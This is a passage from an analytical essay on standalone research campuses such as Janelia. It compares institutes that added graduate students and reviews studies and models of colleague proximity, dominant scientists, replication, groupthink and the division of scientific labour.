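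The Institute usually answers critics by citing its scholars' prizes. It counts 36 Nobel laureates and 46 of the 64 Fields medalists among its past and present scholars, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Mission & History* adds 23 of the 27 winners of the Abel Prize, another major award in mathematics. These figures don't refute Hamming's criticism, because they include people who only visited and people who did their best work before they arrived. The list would be the same even if the Institute had made every great mathematician it attracted slightly worse. But the figures do make it hard to believe that the Institute cut mathematicians off from their field, because most of the field's leaders have spent time there.

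### Institutes that added students

The Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, which Flexner took as his model, operated without students for half a century before becoming a graduate university. Kobler (1970), in *The Rockefeller University Story*, dates the change to 1953. Rockefeller University's *Our History* dates the first class to 1955, the first doctorates to 1959 and the new name to 1965.

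The stated reason for the programme was national need. Time's *Education*, reporting the announcement, said it was meant to give the United States "more and better scientific leadership". A year or so later, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Rockefeller Student* described it as a remedy for a serious shortage of advanced biologists. Ten students started in October 1955, and the plan was to admit 15 to 20 a year, for a total of 75, each with a $3,500 fellowship. Four decades later, Rockefeller University (1996) announced 25 doctorates, about four times as many as Janelia in its best year.

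A different reason became prominent at Rockefeller later. The Institute had trained scores of scientists who became professors and built up research at their universities. By the early 1950s, a university career had become more attractive than one at an institute without students. This is the best historical evidence for the objection to standalone campuses, because the Institute was losing its appeal to good scientists partly for lack of anyone to teach. But the evidence is about recruitment, and the research itself was going very well. Rockefeller scientists had shown in 1944 that genes are made of DNA, and they were among the first to use the electron microscope to see the structures inside cells.

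The change also coincided with the arrival of a new president, Detlev Bronk, who came directly from running Johns Hopkins University in 1953. He may have turned the institute into a university to address its problems, or simply because he preferred universities.

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology institute on the north shore of Long Island, received the right to award doctorates in 1998 and admitted its first class in 1999. It presented the new school as a reform of doctoral training, aiming for students to finish in about four years when American biology students were taking six or more. The school has admitted roughly ten students a year. The laboratory already had doctoral students from Stony Brook University, also on Long Island, so it wasn't short of young people when it founded the school. It wasn't very isolated either, since thousands of scientists came every year for its courses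 and conferences.

The Stowers Institute in Kansas City, Missouri, followed the same path. It opened in 2000, funded by James and Virginia Stowers, who had made their money in investment management. At first its students took their degrees elsewhere, for example at the University of Kansas. Stowers set up its own graduate school in 2011 and admitted the first students in 2012, also in small classes. It said it wanted to train independent biologists and get them into laboratories early.

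The Max Planck Society runs more than 80 research institutes, mostly in Germany. Its institutes have long taken doctoral students, but universities award the degrees. In 1999 the Society and the German universities agreed to set up joint International Max Planck Research Schools, and the first opened in 2000. The stated reasons were to attract more students from abroad and to improve cooperation with universities. The universities had some reason to resent the institutes, which took their best researchers and did little teaching. There are now more than 60 of these schools, with several thousand students.

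### Designs that keep universities close

Some newer institutes have tried to get the benefits of a university without becoming one. The Flatiron Institute is the most useful comparison with Janelia because it is also donor-owned. The Simons Foundation opened it in Manhattan in 2016 for computational research in fields such as astrophysics, biology and neuroscience. It grants no degrees, but several of its centres have had directors who were also professors at New York University, Columbia or Princeton, and doctoral students from other universities visit for a few months at a time. A scientist who joins doesn't have to move a family to the countryside or lose touch with former colleagues.

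Rubin and O'Shea would presumably worry that professors would bring academic habits with them. Flatiron could in principle test whether a donor can protect people from the grant cycle while they work a subway ride from two large universities. A fair test would need to account for the kind of work, because Flatiron's scientists mostly need offices and computers, and a donor who wanted to breed thousands of fish in Manhattan would pay far more for the space.

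The Arc Institute in Palo Alto, California, has gone further. It launched in 2021 with $650 million from a group of technology donors to study complex diseases, in partnership with Stanford University and the University of California's campuses at Berkeley and San Francisco. Arc gives its core investigators renewable eight-year terms of funding. They also hold faculty appointments at a partner university, which allow them to supervise its doctoral students. An investigator whom Arc later dropped would at least have a university connection and some former students, unlike the people who now have to close rodent laboratories at Janelia. Arc is too young for anyone to have finished a second term.

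The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) is remote but has many students, so it helps separate the effects of distance from those of scarce students. The Japanese government built it on an island about 1,500 kilometres from Tokyo, partly to develop the island's economy. It became a degree-granting graduate university in 2011, and its first class of 34 arrived in 2012. It now has roughly 300 doctoral students in about 90 research groups, or more than three per group, far more than Janelia has. Most of them come from outside Japan. OIST teaches in English and supports all of its students financially. A remote site evidently doesn't prevent an institute from recruiting students if it is willing to pay for them.

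| Institute | Site | Students | University tie | Who picks the research areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study | Edge of Princeton | None | Informal, with Princeton | Scholars choose their own subjects; trustees and professors shape the four schools |
| Rockefeller | Manhattan | Own doctorates since 1959 | Is now a university | Heads of laboratories, after the leadership hires them |
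| Cold Spring Harbor | Long Island | Own school since 1999 | Stony Brook also sends students | Heads of laboratories, within fields the leadership hires for |
| Stowers | Kansas City | Own school since 2012 | Earlier students took degrees at universities | Heads of laboratories, within basic biology |
| Max Planck Society | Many cities, mostly German | Several thousand | Universities award the degrees | Society picks directors; directors pick the topics |
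| Flatiron | Manhattan | Visitors only | Joint posts with universities | Simons Foundation picks the centres |
| Arc | Palo Alto | From partner universities | Three partner universities | Investigators; leadership picks the large joint projects |
| OIST | Okinawa | About 300 | Is a university | Professors, after the leadership hires them |

University ties don't do much to limit the power of whoever sets the agenda. The Simons Foundation chose Flatiron's fields just as HHMI chose Janelia's, and could close a centre. The Max Planck Society has thousands of students, but its directors are still very powerful. When a director retires, the Society often gives the department to someone who works on something else, so each department depends on one person's taste almost by design. But the Society has hundreds of directors, which limits the damage any one of them can do.

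### Does adding students show that isolation hurt?

Rockefeller, Cold Spring Harbor and Stowers all started without students of their own and later added them, but isolation doesn't appear to be the reason. If it were, the most isolated institutes should have added students soonest. Rockefeller, which changed first, is in Manhattan, and Stowers is in the middle of a city, close to a university campus. Janelia, which is much further from its partner universities, has let its student numbers fall, and the Institute for Advanced Study has gone without students for more than ninety years. This is a very small sample.

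One rival explanation is that institutes take students as cheap labour. This fits the Max Planck Society best, where doctoral students do much of the laboratory work. Until a reform in 2015, the Society paid many of them with stipends that lacked the social insurance of an ordinary job. The explanation fits the American institutes badly, because ten students a year can't do much of the work of an institute with hundreds of staff, and each student needs courses, examiners and several years of supervision. Rockefeller could have hired technicians in 1955 if it had wanted more workers.

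Prestige explains better than a shortage of students why Cold Spring Harbor and Stowers wanted to award their own degrees. A shortage can't be the reason, because both already had students through universities. With its own school, an institute controls admissions and puts its name on the doctorate. This may also attract better applicants, so it is hard to separate a desire for prestige from a need for good students. Both institutes may also have copied Rockefeller, a famous institute in the same field whose small graduate school had done well. But Cold Spring Harbor waited more than forty years to follow Rockefeller, so imitation can't explain the timing.

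The comparison is also limited because it includes only institutes that survived. The Worcester Foundation in Massachusetts, where scientists did much of the early work on the contraceptive pill, was independent for half a century before it merged with a state medical school in 1997. If institutes without students tend to run out of money and close or merge, the survivors will mostly have students, even if the students did nothing for the research. A graduate school could help an institute survive just by bringing in tuition grants, alumni and political support.

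An institute can also do excellent science without a graduate school and still close. The Basel Institute for Immunology in Switzerland, funded solely by the drug company Roche, opened in 1971 with no departments and very few permanent posts. Three of its scientists won Nobel Prizes for work on the immune system, and nothing in its scientific record suggests that a lack of students hurt it. Roche closed it in 2000 because it wanted to use the site for medical genomics.

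## Statistical studies of distance, students and dominant scientists

There are too few standalone institutes to separate, from their histories, the effect of distance or of students from everything else that differed between them. Statistical studies can follow thousands of scientists, but scientists choose where they work. Productive people tend to cluster, so a department full of good researchers doesn't show that working near them makes anyone better. Some of the most useful studies get round this with a natural experiment, an outside event that changes some researchers' circumstances almost at random. The events in the studies here are an asbestos ban, a political purge and the early deaths of eminent scientists.

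### Laboratories that had to move

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied what happens when laboratories that didn't choose each other become neighbours. He used forced moves at the Jussieu campus in Paris, home of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie. The campus was full of asbestos, which the French government banned from public buildings in 1996. From 1997 a separate public agency cleared the campus section by section, and laboratories had to move, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. Catalini followed 328 laboratories and the 39,527 papers they published between 1980 and 2010.

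Catalini compared how often each pair of laboratories wrote papers together before and after a move, using pairs whose situation hadn't changed as a control. He counted two laboratories as neighbours if they were in the same tower or connecting building. Joint work didn't start rising before the move, as would be expected if influential scientists had persuaded the agency to put them beside the partners they wanted.

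| | Pairs that became neighbours | Pairs that the moves separated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 383 | 248 |
| Chance of a joint paper in a given year | Up 1.5 percentage points | No clear change |
| The same, for pairs with dissimilar topics | Up 1.8 points | No clear change |
| The same, for pairs with similar topics | No clear change | Down 2.0 points |
| Overlap in the literature they cite | Rises | Falls |
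| Joint papers in the most-cited quarter | More | Fewer |

Catalini reports a 3.5-fold increase in the likelihood of collaboration as the main effect. The absolute effect is small, because only 0.4% of all pairs collaborated in any one year. If all 383 pairs had been neighbours at once, the moves would have produced five or six extra collaborating pairs a year. Collaboration did not increase until at least two years after a move.

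The increase came mostly from laboratories whose earlier papers had few keywords in common, though this split by topic is statistically weaker than the main result. Catalini argues that scientists in the same field already meet at conferences and read the same journals, while a chemist may never hear about a useful physicist two towers away. When dissimilar neighbours worked together, their best papers also attracted more citations. These findings support Janelia's design quite well, since Rubin wanted biologists, physicists and chemists to run into each other. They give less reason to build a campus for people who work in one field and already know each other.

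Catalini's data also give some support to the worry about monoculture. Neighbouring laboratories cited increasingly similar literature, even when Catalini excluded the papers they wrote together. After five years or more, the overlap was 20% higher. But an average pair scored only 0.17 on a scale where 1 means identical references, so a 20% rise would bring it to about 0.2. Their reading had drifted closer, but they were far from all thinking alike. Catalini's charts stop about six years after a move, and Janelia's group leaders can stay for ten, so the drift there could go further.

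Laboratories that the moves separated came to read less similar work. If the same happens when people leave universities for a campus, they should become more like their new colleagues and less like their old ones. That could make the campus less intellectually varied while making the field slightly more so.

During the moves, the share of foreign institutions among the affiliations on the Paris laboratories' papers also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Within the university, work with new neighbours increased, but work with laboratories elsewhere on the campus fell by more than twice as much. Catalini suggests that the moves may have given people worse neighbours than they would have chosen, so they worked more within their own groups. He also allows for the opposite explanation, that interesting new neighbours made distant partners less appealing. A campus like Janelia, which picks its scientists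 carefully, would avoid the problem of poor neighbours but might make distant partners even less appealing.

### Departments that lost their colleagues

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which then included most German professors. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the dismissals to test whether scientists become less productive when they lose good colleagues. He collected data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938.

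According to an earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), the universities lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians within two years. Many of these scientists were among the best in their fields, and the universities couldn't replace most of them quickly. Some departments lost nobody and others lost up to 60% of their professors, according to the Progress Forum's summary of *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a later paper by Waldinger. Waldinger could therefore compare the scientists who stayed in badly hit departments with those in departments that had lost nobody.

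Waldinger found no sign that losing colleagues made the scientists left behind in the badly hit departments less productive, even when the people who left were outstanding. He got the same result when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as other theoretical physicists. He admits that this contradicts most researchers' belief that brilliant colleagues make the people around them more productive.

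Losing a co-author had a different effect. In the working paper, Waldinger estimated that losing one of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The effect came entirely from people who had written together within the previous four years, and many of those partners worked at different universities. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, whom Waldinger cites, studied a very different event, the death of a prolific co-author, and found a roughly similar fall of 5% to 10% among modern life scientists.

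The dismissals could have affected the remaining scientists in other ways, such as by opening up jobs or changing who received funding. Waldinger checked for changes in incentives and funding and for the number of committed Nazis in each department, and concluded that these factors were unlikely to explain his results. Two effects could still have cancelled out if the remaining scientists lost stimulating colleagues but inherited their equipment.

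According to the forum summary of *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, however, dismissing 10% of a department's scientists did reduce the department's output, by 0.2 standard deviations. Output can fall simply because the people who left no longer publish there, even if those who stayed are as productive as before. Similarly, hiring excellent scientists will make a campus productive, but it doesn't follow that they will make each other more productive by being in one place.

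### How both results can hold

Catalini found that neighbours matter, and his clearest result on collaboration is about people gaining them. Waldinger found that they mostly don't matter, but he studied people losing them. *What's New Under the Sun*, a newsletter about research on innovation, uses the Paris study to argue that closeness matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping one going, since people who already know each other can continue at a distance. German physicists in the 1930s, for instance, wrote to one another constantly and met at conferences.

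Waldinger measured how much scientists published and how often others cited their work, while Catalini looked at whom they worked with and what they read. A scientist can change research direction because of a new neighbour and still publish the same number of papers. A new collaboration can also replace an old one, as seems to have happened in Paris.

Catalini's estimate for separated pairs is imprecise, so he could have missed a modest drop in collaboration. Pairs in similar fields did seem to collaborate less after separation, perhaps because their projects were worth doing only when meetings were easy. Separated pairs that continued to work together produced fewer highly cited papers, so distance may harm the quality of joint work more than its quantity.

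More recent studies have found similar results. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed about 20 million papers and 4 million patents and found that teams spread over several places were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. *Network and Productivity*, a working paper on patents, estimates that nearby relationships are up to two thirds more beneficial to inventors than distant ones. Neither result comes from an event like the asbestos removal, so the differences may arise because people save their best ideas for nearby colleagues.

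The isolation objection may apply more to Janelia's many postdocs than to the group leaders whom critics usually have in mind. A scientist who arrives with twenty years of contacts will probably keep most of them, while someone who comes straight from a doctorate has few and will mostly get to know the people on site.

Visits can probably provide some of the benefits of working near each other permanently. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which researchers at one university attended 90-minute sessions to share information about their work. Pairs randomly assigned to the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. This is encouraging for Janelia's conferences, provided that its postdocs attend them.

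### What doctoral students contribute

The best count of students' contribution to research comes from Quebec. In *On the shoulders of students?*, Larivière (2012) matched the names of all 27,393 people enrolled in doctoral programmes there between 2000 and 2007 to author names on journal articles. Many researchers share a surname and initials, so he had to discard about nine in ten of the first matches.

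Doctoral students wrote or co-wrote about 30% of Quebec university papers in both the health sciences and the natural sciences and engineering, compared with 19% in the social sciences and 13% in the humanities. Almost two thirds of the students in health had published at least one paper during their studies, compared with 4% in the arts and humanities. Students in laboratories join their supervisor's projects and often submit a set of articles as their thesis, while history students mostly work alone and write a book-length thesis.

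A biology campus without students would probably lose less than 30% of its papers. Larivière counted a paper as a student's if any author had been enrolled that year or the year before, however little that person had done. Papers with students averaged 18.9 authors and other papers 9.8, a gap that comes largely from physics. Larivière remarks that the student looks like an "extra" author added to the team. Most of these papers would presumably have existed without the student, though perhaps later or in a worse form, and a campus can hire someone else to do the work.

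Larivière's data also give some reason to doubt that students protect an institute from monoculture. In the sciences, papers with a student author were less likely than others to have a foreign co-author. He also cites a survey of 104 graduate students in Quebec, in which more than 92% said that their supervisor had helped to define their research project. Students who arrive with their own unsettling questions seem to be unusual, at least in the laboratory sciences. However, Larivière also mentions Shinn's study of one physics laboratory, which found that junior researchers' results were more precise than those of their seniors and often ended controversies. Students may therefore help more by checking results than by changing which questions an institute studies.

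The evidence on training is somewhat favourable to standalone campuses. Quebec students who published during their doctorate were more likely to finish it, and in the sciences those who had published nothing published less after graduating. Larivière says he can't tell cause from effect, since able students may do well at everything. But if working inside an active research group helps, Janelia's students are well placed, and the objection is that it has so few of them.

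### Students, postdocs and technicians

Conti and Liu's *Bringing the lab back in* (2015) compared laboratories with different mixes of staff. This is closer to the choice a campus faces than Larivière's comparison of papers with and without students. Conti and Liu used full personnel lists from the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1966 and 2000. According to *Who to Hire?*, a summary of the study by the supplier Fisher Scientific, the data covered 119 laboratory heads, 5,694 members and 7,844 papers. An average laboratory had about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians.

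Postdocs accounted for the large majority of the department's papers. For breakthrough papers, Conti and Liu found that graduate students contributed as much as postdocs who had their own outside funding. Technicians also contributed substantially to breakthroughs.

In 2019, Janelia averaged a little over two postdocs, nearly two scientific staff and less than half a student per laboratory. It had about as many staff per laboratory as MIT had technicians, but far fewer students. If the MIT results apply to Janelia, it should have little trouble producing papers in general but may be missing some breakthroughs. However, Janelia's scientific staff include experienced researchers and may well do what a good student does at MIT. The MIT study also can't rule out that laboratories close to a discovery attract the best students.

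HHMI's ban on government fellowships means that Janelia can have few postdocs with outside funding. It's hard to say whether this matters. If winning a fellowship is just a sign of talent, Janelia can find equally talented people and pay them itself. But if outside money matters because it lets postdocs pursue ideas that the head of their laboratory doesn't like, Janelia's own salaries can't replace it.

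Postdocs may also be poorly suited to the slow, risky work that Janelia exists to do. *Contribution of postdoctoral fellows to fast-moving and competitive scientific research* reports that postdocs, unlike students, are especially likely to work on projects where rivals are close behind. This is unsurprising, because a postdoc needs papers within a few years to get a permanent job.

Gaulin's *How Researcher Productivity Shifts and What It Means for Lab Operations* describes a study in *Science* which found that researchers are more likely early in their careers to publish work that disrupts existing ideas. A campus without a graduate school can still have this advantage, because postdocs and new group leaders are also early in their careers.

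Waldinger's German data may provide the strongest evidence for the talent-pipeline objection. In the abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, he reports that the quality of local professors mattered a great deal to how their doctoral students fared but made no difference to other professors. He suggests that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network elsewhere. A campus that gathers excellent scientists but admits almost no students therefore loses most of the benefit those scientists could bring to students.

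How much is lost depends on whether postdocs benefit in the same way and on how well the scientists' old universities fill the posts they left. Postdocs also have incomplete networks, so they probably benefit somewhat, but the abstract doesn't mention them.

### Universities that hire their own graduates

An institute can also become inward-looking by hiring people it trained, a practice critics call academic inbreeding. *Navel Gazing* (Horta, Veloso and Grediaga, 2010) compared academics in Mexico who worked at the university that had awarded their doctorate with those who had trained elsewhere. The home-grown academics published 15% fewer peer-reviewed papers on average and were about 40% less likely to exchange information critical to their work with colleagues at other institutions. The disadvantage appeared even in leading research universities.

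These results are correlations. Somebody who never leaves may have family nearby, less ambition or fewer offers, and any of these could explain a shorter publication list. The result about outside contacts is harder to dismiss, because it's what one would expect if people who stay never have to build a network. Horta's (2013) follow-up, *Deepening our understanding of academic inbreeding effects*, found that academics who had changed institution once didn't differ much from those who had moved more often, so one move seems to provide most of the benefit.

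This evidence counts in Janelia's favour. A campus that grants no degrees can't hire its own graduates, and practically everyone who works there has already moved at least once. Fixing the shortage of students can therefore make monoculture somewhat more likely, because an institute that sets up a graduate school, as Stowers and Cold Spring Harbor did, may be tempted to hire its own graduates. With around ten students a year the temptation is manageable, and a rule against hiring them straight after graduation would remove most of it.

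Janelia could still develop a form of the same habit by promoting its own postdocs to group leader. If Horta's results apply to postdocs, a campus should require them to work elsewhere before they return as group leaders.

### What happens when a dominant scientist dies

The remaining studies are about leadership and concentration. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, asked whether eminent scientists keep others out of their fields. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The researchers identified nearly 13,000 elite life scientists in the United States, of whom 452 died while still active, at an average age of about 61. They compared the small research areas around each dead scientist's papers with similar areas whose eminent scientist was still alive.

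After the death, the star's collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the area. Everyone else published about 8% more, which made up for the loss within five years. The new papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different literature. Many of the authors hadn't worked in the area before, so the increase didn't come mainly from the star's old rivals.

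Eight per cent is a modest effect, but the comparison is persuasive because a scientist's death in mid-career has little to do with what was about to happen in the field. It is less clear how stars keep people out while they are alive. Few of those who died had held positions that would have let them block others directly, such as a journal editorship or a seat on a grant committee. But newcomers were less likely to enter when the star's collaborators held such positions, or when researchers in the area formed a close group. Outsiders may have doubted that they would get a fair hearing.

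A donor that owns a campus has much more direct power than these stars had, but the study is informative only about the effect on outsiders, not on the people inside. If 100 people at Janelia work on Danionella with equipment that nobody else can afford, a young scientist elsewhere may reasonably decide to study something different. Research on Danionella would then depend even more on Janelia's view of the topic. But Janelia shares its tools widely, which should make entry easier than it was in some of the areas Azoulay and colleagues studied.

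There is also an argument here for Janelia's 15-year limit on research areas, since a scheduled closure could open a field to outsiders, as a star scientist's death does. But this works only if the scientists who leave don't continue to dominate the field from their next jobs, and if universities still have the money to take it up.

The results suggest that dominance has a drawback that is hard to see while the dominant person is still there, because nobody can count the papers that outsiders decided not to write. They don't show that fields are better off without stars, since the collaborators' losses are real and a star may have been essential in getting an area started.

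### Centralised communities and replication

The number of papers in a field is a poor measure of whether they are right. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked more than 50,000 published claims that a drug or chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared the claims with data from LINCS L1000, a large programme that measured such effects automatically in cultured cells. A claim passed if the data showed an effect in the same direction.

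Claims that appeared in a single paper passed 19% more often than chance would predict. Claims that appeared in several papers passed 45.5% more often, though this figure has a wide margin of error. So support from several papers made a claim more believable.

Danchev and colleagues looked at about 2,500 claims with at least two published findings each. Claims from centralised communities, where the same authors appear on many of the papers and the teams use similar methods, were less likely to pass than claims from communities with independent teams and varied methods. Formal models of communication among researchers offer one reason to expect this. A simpler reason is that if five papers on a claim come from overlapping teams using the same technique, one flaw in the technique can produce all five findings.

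The cause is uncertain. Centralised groups may take on harder problems, or study effects that occur in living tissue but not in the cells that the programme tested. In either case, their claims would fail more often even if the researchers had not influenced each other.

In a later study that also covered gene regulation, *Prediction of robust scientific facts from literature*, Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2022) found that the results most likely to replicate came from research with a narrow scientific focus, by people who had few social and institutional ties to one another. Two of the three also worked on the earlier study, so this isn't a fully independent check. A campus tends to combine a narrow focus with close ties. On this evidence, there is nothing wrong with a donor concentrating on one problem, but there is a risk in putting most of the people who work on it in the same institution.

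The share of a field that a campus employs therefore matters a great deal. When Janelia's scientists published on the fruit fly's brain, hundreds of university laboratories could check their work. Very few laboratories outside Janelia keep Danionella. Until more do, Janelia's claims about the fish's brain will come from the kind of community that did worst in these data, a small group that shares buildings, microscopes and often authors. Catalini found that neighbours in Paris came to cite similar literature within a few years, which suggests that even teams that start out independent may not stay that way.

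Janelia gives away its tools, which lets outsiders repeat an experiment but also means that hundreds of laboratories may be using the same dyes. If one of these dyes gives misleading results, every laboratory that uses it will get the same error.

### No study compares the campuses themselves

All these studies cover universities or research to which universities contribute heavily, and those on laboratory staffing, star scientists and replication come from the life sciences. No two laboratories in Catalini's data were more than 450 metres apart, so his study is much more relevant to what happens inside Janelia's main building than to the campus's distance from Washington. Waldinger's scientists had lost colleagues but still worked in university towns and had students to teach.

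No one has compared standalone campuses that have students with those that don't. There are perhaps a few dozen standalone campuses in the world, so it would be hard to get reliable results even from a careful comparison.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI's university investigators with equally accomplished scientists who depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. Both groups worked at universities and similar institutions, so the study is evidence for the value of long-term funding, and it suggests that a donor can get good results from such funding without building a campus. The next step would be to compare those investigators with Janelia's group leaders, who have the same donor and a different setting, but the results would be hard to interpret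 because HHMI chose the two groups by different criteria.

The closures of 2026 could help with this. Janelia's rodent laboratories have to leave because of the animals they study, apparently not because their work was poor. In the mid-2030s, a study could compare them with the laboratories that stayed, to check whether moving to universities changed whom they work with, what they cite and how many students they train. But even with more than 600 pairs of laboratories, some of the Paris study's estimates were imprecise. With eight laboratories at most, only a very large effect would show up.

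## Models and laboratory experiments on how groups lose good ideas

Eight rodent laboratories are too few to show how close contact affects a group's judgement. In a computer model or a laboratory experiment, a researcher can decide who talks to whom and run the same problem many times. These methods are less realistic, because the "scientists" are either simulated agents or volunteers who may have just met.

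### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971. He based it on four American failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the decision to push into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two decisions he thought officials had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In his account, members of a close group under stress keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and pressure anyone who dissents. The group then considers few alternatives and makes no plans for failure.

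Janis thought cohesion, the members' attachment to each other and to the group, was the most important cause. He also blamed insulation from outsiders, leaders who push their own preferred answer and the lack of a methodical procedure. Cohesion and insulation are also reasons to worry about scientists who live, eat and drink together thirty miles outside Washington.

His method was weak, though, because he started with decisions he already knew had gone badly, and it's easy to find suppressed doubts in the records of a disaster. According to *The Psychologist*, he relied on case studies and apparently considered experiments sterile. Other psychologists ran the experiments, and Esser (1998) reviewed eleven of them, along with the later case studies, in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*.

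The evidence mostly doesn't support Janis's prediction that cohesion leads to groupthink. In one experiment, groups of friends showed no more groupthink than groups of strangers. In three others, members of cohesive groups held back their opinions less than members of looser groups did. A meta-analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although there were signs of harm in large groups held together by personal liking. Analyses of Janis's historical cases didn't find that cohesion predicted groupthink either.

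Only one experiment tested insulation. The insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis expected, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often.

There is much better evidence that directive leadership harms group discussion. Groups whose leaders pushed a preferred answer generally discussed fewer solutions and used less of their members' information. In one study that Esser describes, these groups tended to adopt the leader's solution even though their members privately agreed with it less. Something similar happened at Janelia, where the scientists who disagreed with the closures would speak only anonymously. Groups with clear decision procedures also tended to do better.

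These experiments may leave out what matters on a campus. In one task, volunteers ranked the items left after a ship fire by their value for survival, and nobody's job depended on the answer. Telling volunteers that their personalities are compatible doesn't make them cohesive in the way that neighbours of ten years are, so failing to find an effect of cohesion is fairly weak evidence that there is none. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the theory and concluded that researchers had adequately tested only a few. This limited evidence supports the objection about powerful leaders better than the one about close quarters.

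### Why a field gains by splitting up

Philosophers of science have shown that a group can lose a good idea even when everyone in it is honest and reasonable. Groupthink, by contrast, requires people to hide doubts or bully dissenters.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them, and the problem remains unsolved. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the field would have done better if some had tried the less promising method.

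The reason is diminishing returns. Kitcher supposes that a method worked on by *n* people succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's chance of success given unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With *N* people in total, the best number to put on the better method (method 1) is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

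Suppose there are 20 chemists, the methods have ceilings of 50% and 30%, and *k* is 0.2. If everyone uses the better method, the field succeeds 49% of the time. The formula puts 11 people on the better method and 9 on the worse one, and the chance of success rises to about 70%. The last nine people added almost nothing to a method that already had eleven. (If the methods could both succeed, independently of each other, the same split would still give about 58%.)

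Kitcher's argument doesn't always favour dividing researchers between methods. He also considers methods that need a critical mass of people before they yield much. If a field is too small to exhaust even one method, all its members should work on the better one. This is a respectable argument for a campus that concentrates on one problem, and it is strongest for a young field with few people.

Kitcher shows that ambition can lead scientists to divide themselves among methods. If whoever solves the structure wins a prize, a chemist may prefer a 30% method with few rivals to a 50% method with many. With the numbers above, prize-hunters would settle at 14 and 6, for a 68% chance of success, nearly as good as the best split. Janelia's founders wanted to free scientists from such competition for individual credit. If they succeeded, they also removed one incentive for scientists to spread out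 across methods, so the leadership has to spread them out itself.

Kitcher compares the problem to that of a "philosopher-monarch" who can direct every scientist and judges the merits of theories unerringly. The head of a donor-owned campus has much of the monarch's power to direct scientists but, as Rubin and O'Shea admitted about themselves, no special claim to unerring judgment.

When a method needs a critical mass of researchers, nobody wants to be the first to leave the popular method for it, because one person working on it alone will achieve nothing. A laboratory head can solve this by moving a whole team at once. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a field more flexible. HHMI's decision to move 100 scientists to Danionella is a good example. But in Kitcher's model, autocracy helps because one laboratory moves while the others stay where they are.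 An institute that employed most of a field could just as easily move everyone onto the same method.

### How sharing results can kill a good method

Kitcher's chemists fail to spread out across research methods. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes a field that starts out divided and then agrees too soon.

He begins with four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the standard one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both get discouraging results, each of which had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse. All four hear about both results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, which lowers their estimates to 0.18, 0.30,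 0.32 and 0.46. Because every estimate is now below one half, nobody tries the new treatment again, and the group gets no further evidence about it.

The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56. She would have carried on, and her next trial might have corrected the mistake.

Researchers learn about the new treatment only if somebody uses it, and using the old one teaches them nothing about the new one. If either condition were missing, evidence about the new treatment would keep arriving and the group would eventually recover.

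Zollman then simulated this with larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each simulated researcher starts with a random belief, uses the method that looks better, sees their own results and their neighbours', and updates their belief. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one. He compared a circle, in which researchers see only the results of the people on either side, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everything. He also tried a wheel, a circle plus one person connected to everybody.

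In 10,000 runs of each network, groups linked in a circle found the better method most often, and groups in which everyone was linked to everyone else found it least often. The fully linked groups were much faster when they succeeded. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. The proportion of possible links that existed predicted failure better than any other common measure. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one link would have cut the group in two.

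In a sparse network, a run of bad luck influences only a few people. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people switched methods in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. In the sparse network, a few people kept testing the new method, and when their luck improved, word of their results spread to the others.

The wheel's central researcher resembles a famous scientist whom everyone watches. The wheel did worse than the circle, but Zollman's wider tests suggest that this was because it had more links. Among six-person networks, he found no relationship between how unequally the links were distributed and how often the group succeeded. So the model gives less support than one might expect to the idea that a prominent person misleads a field merely by being prominent.

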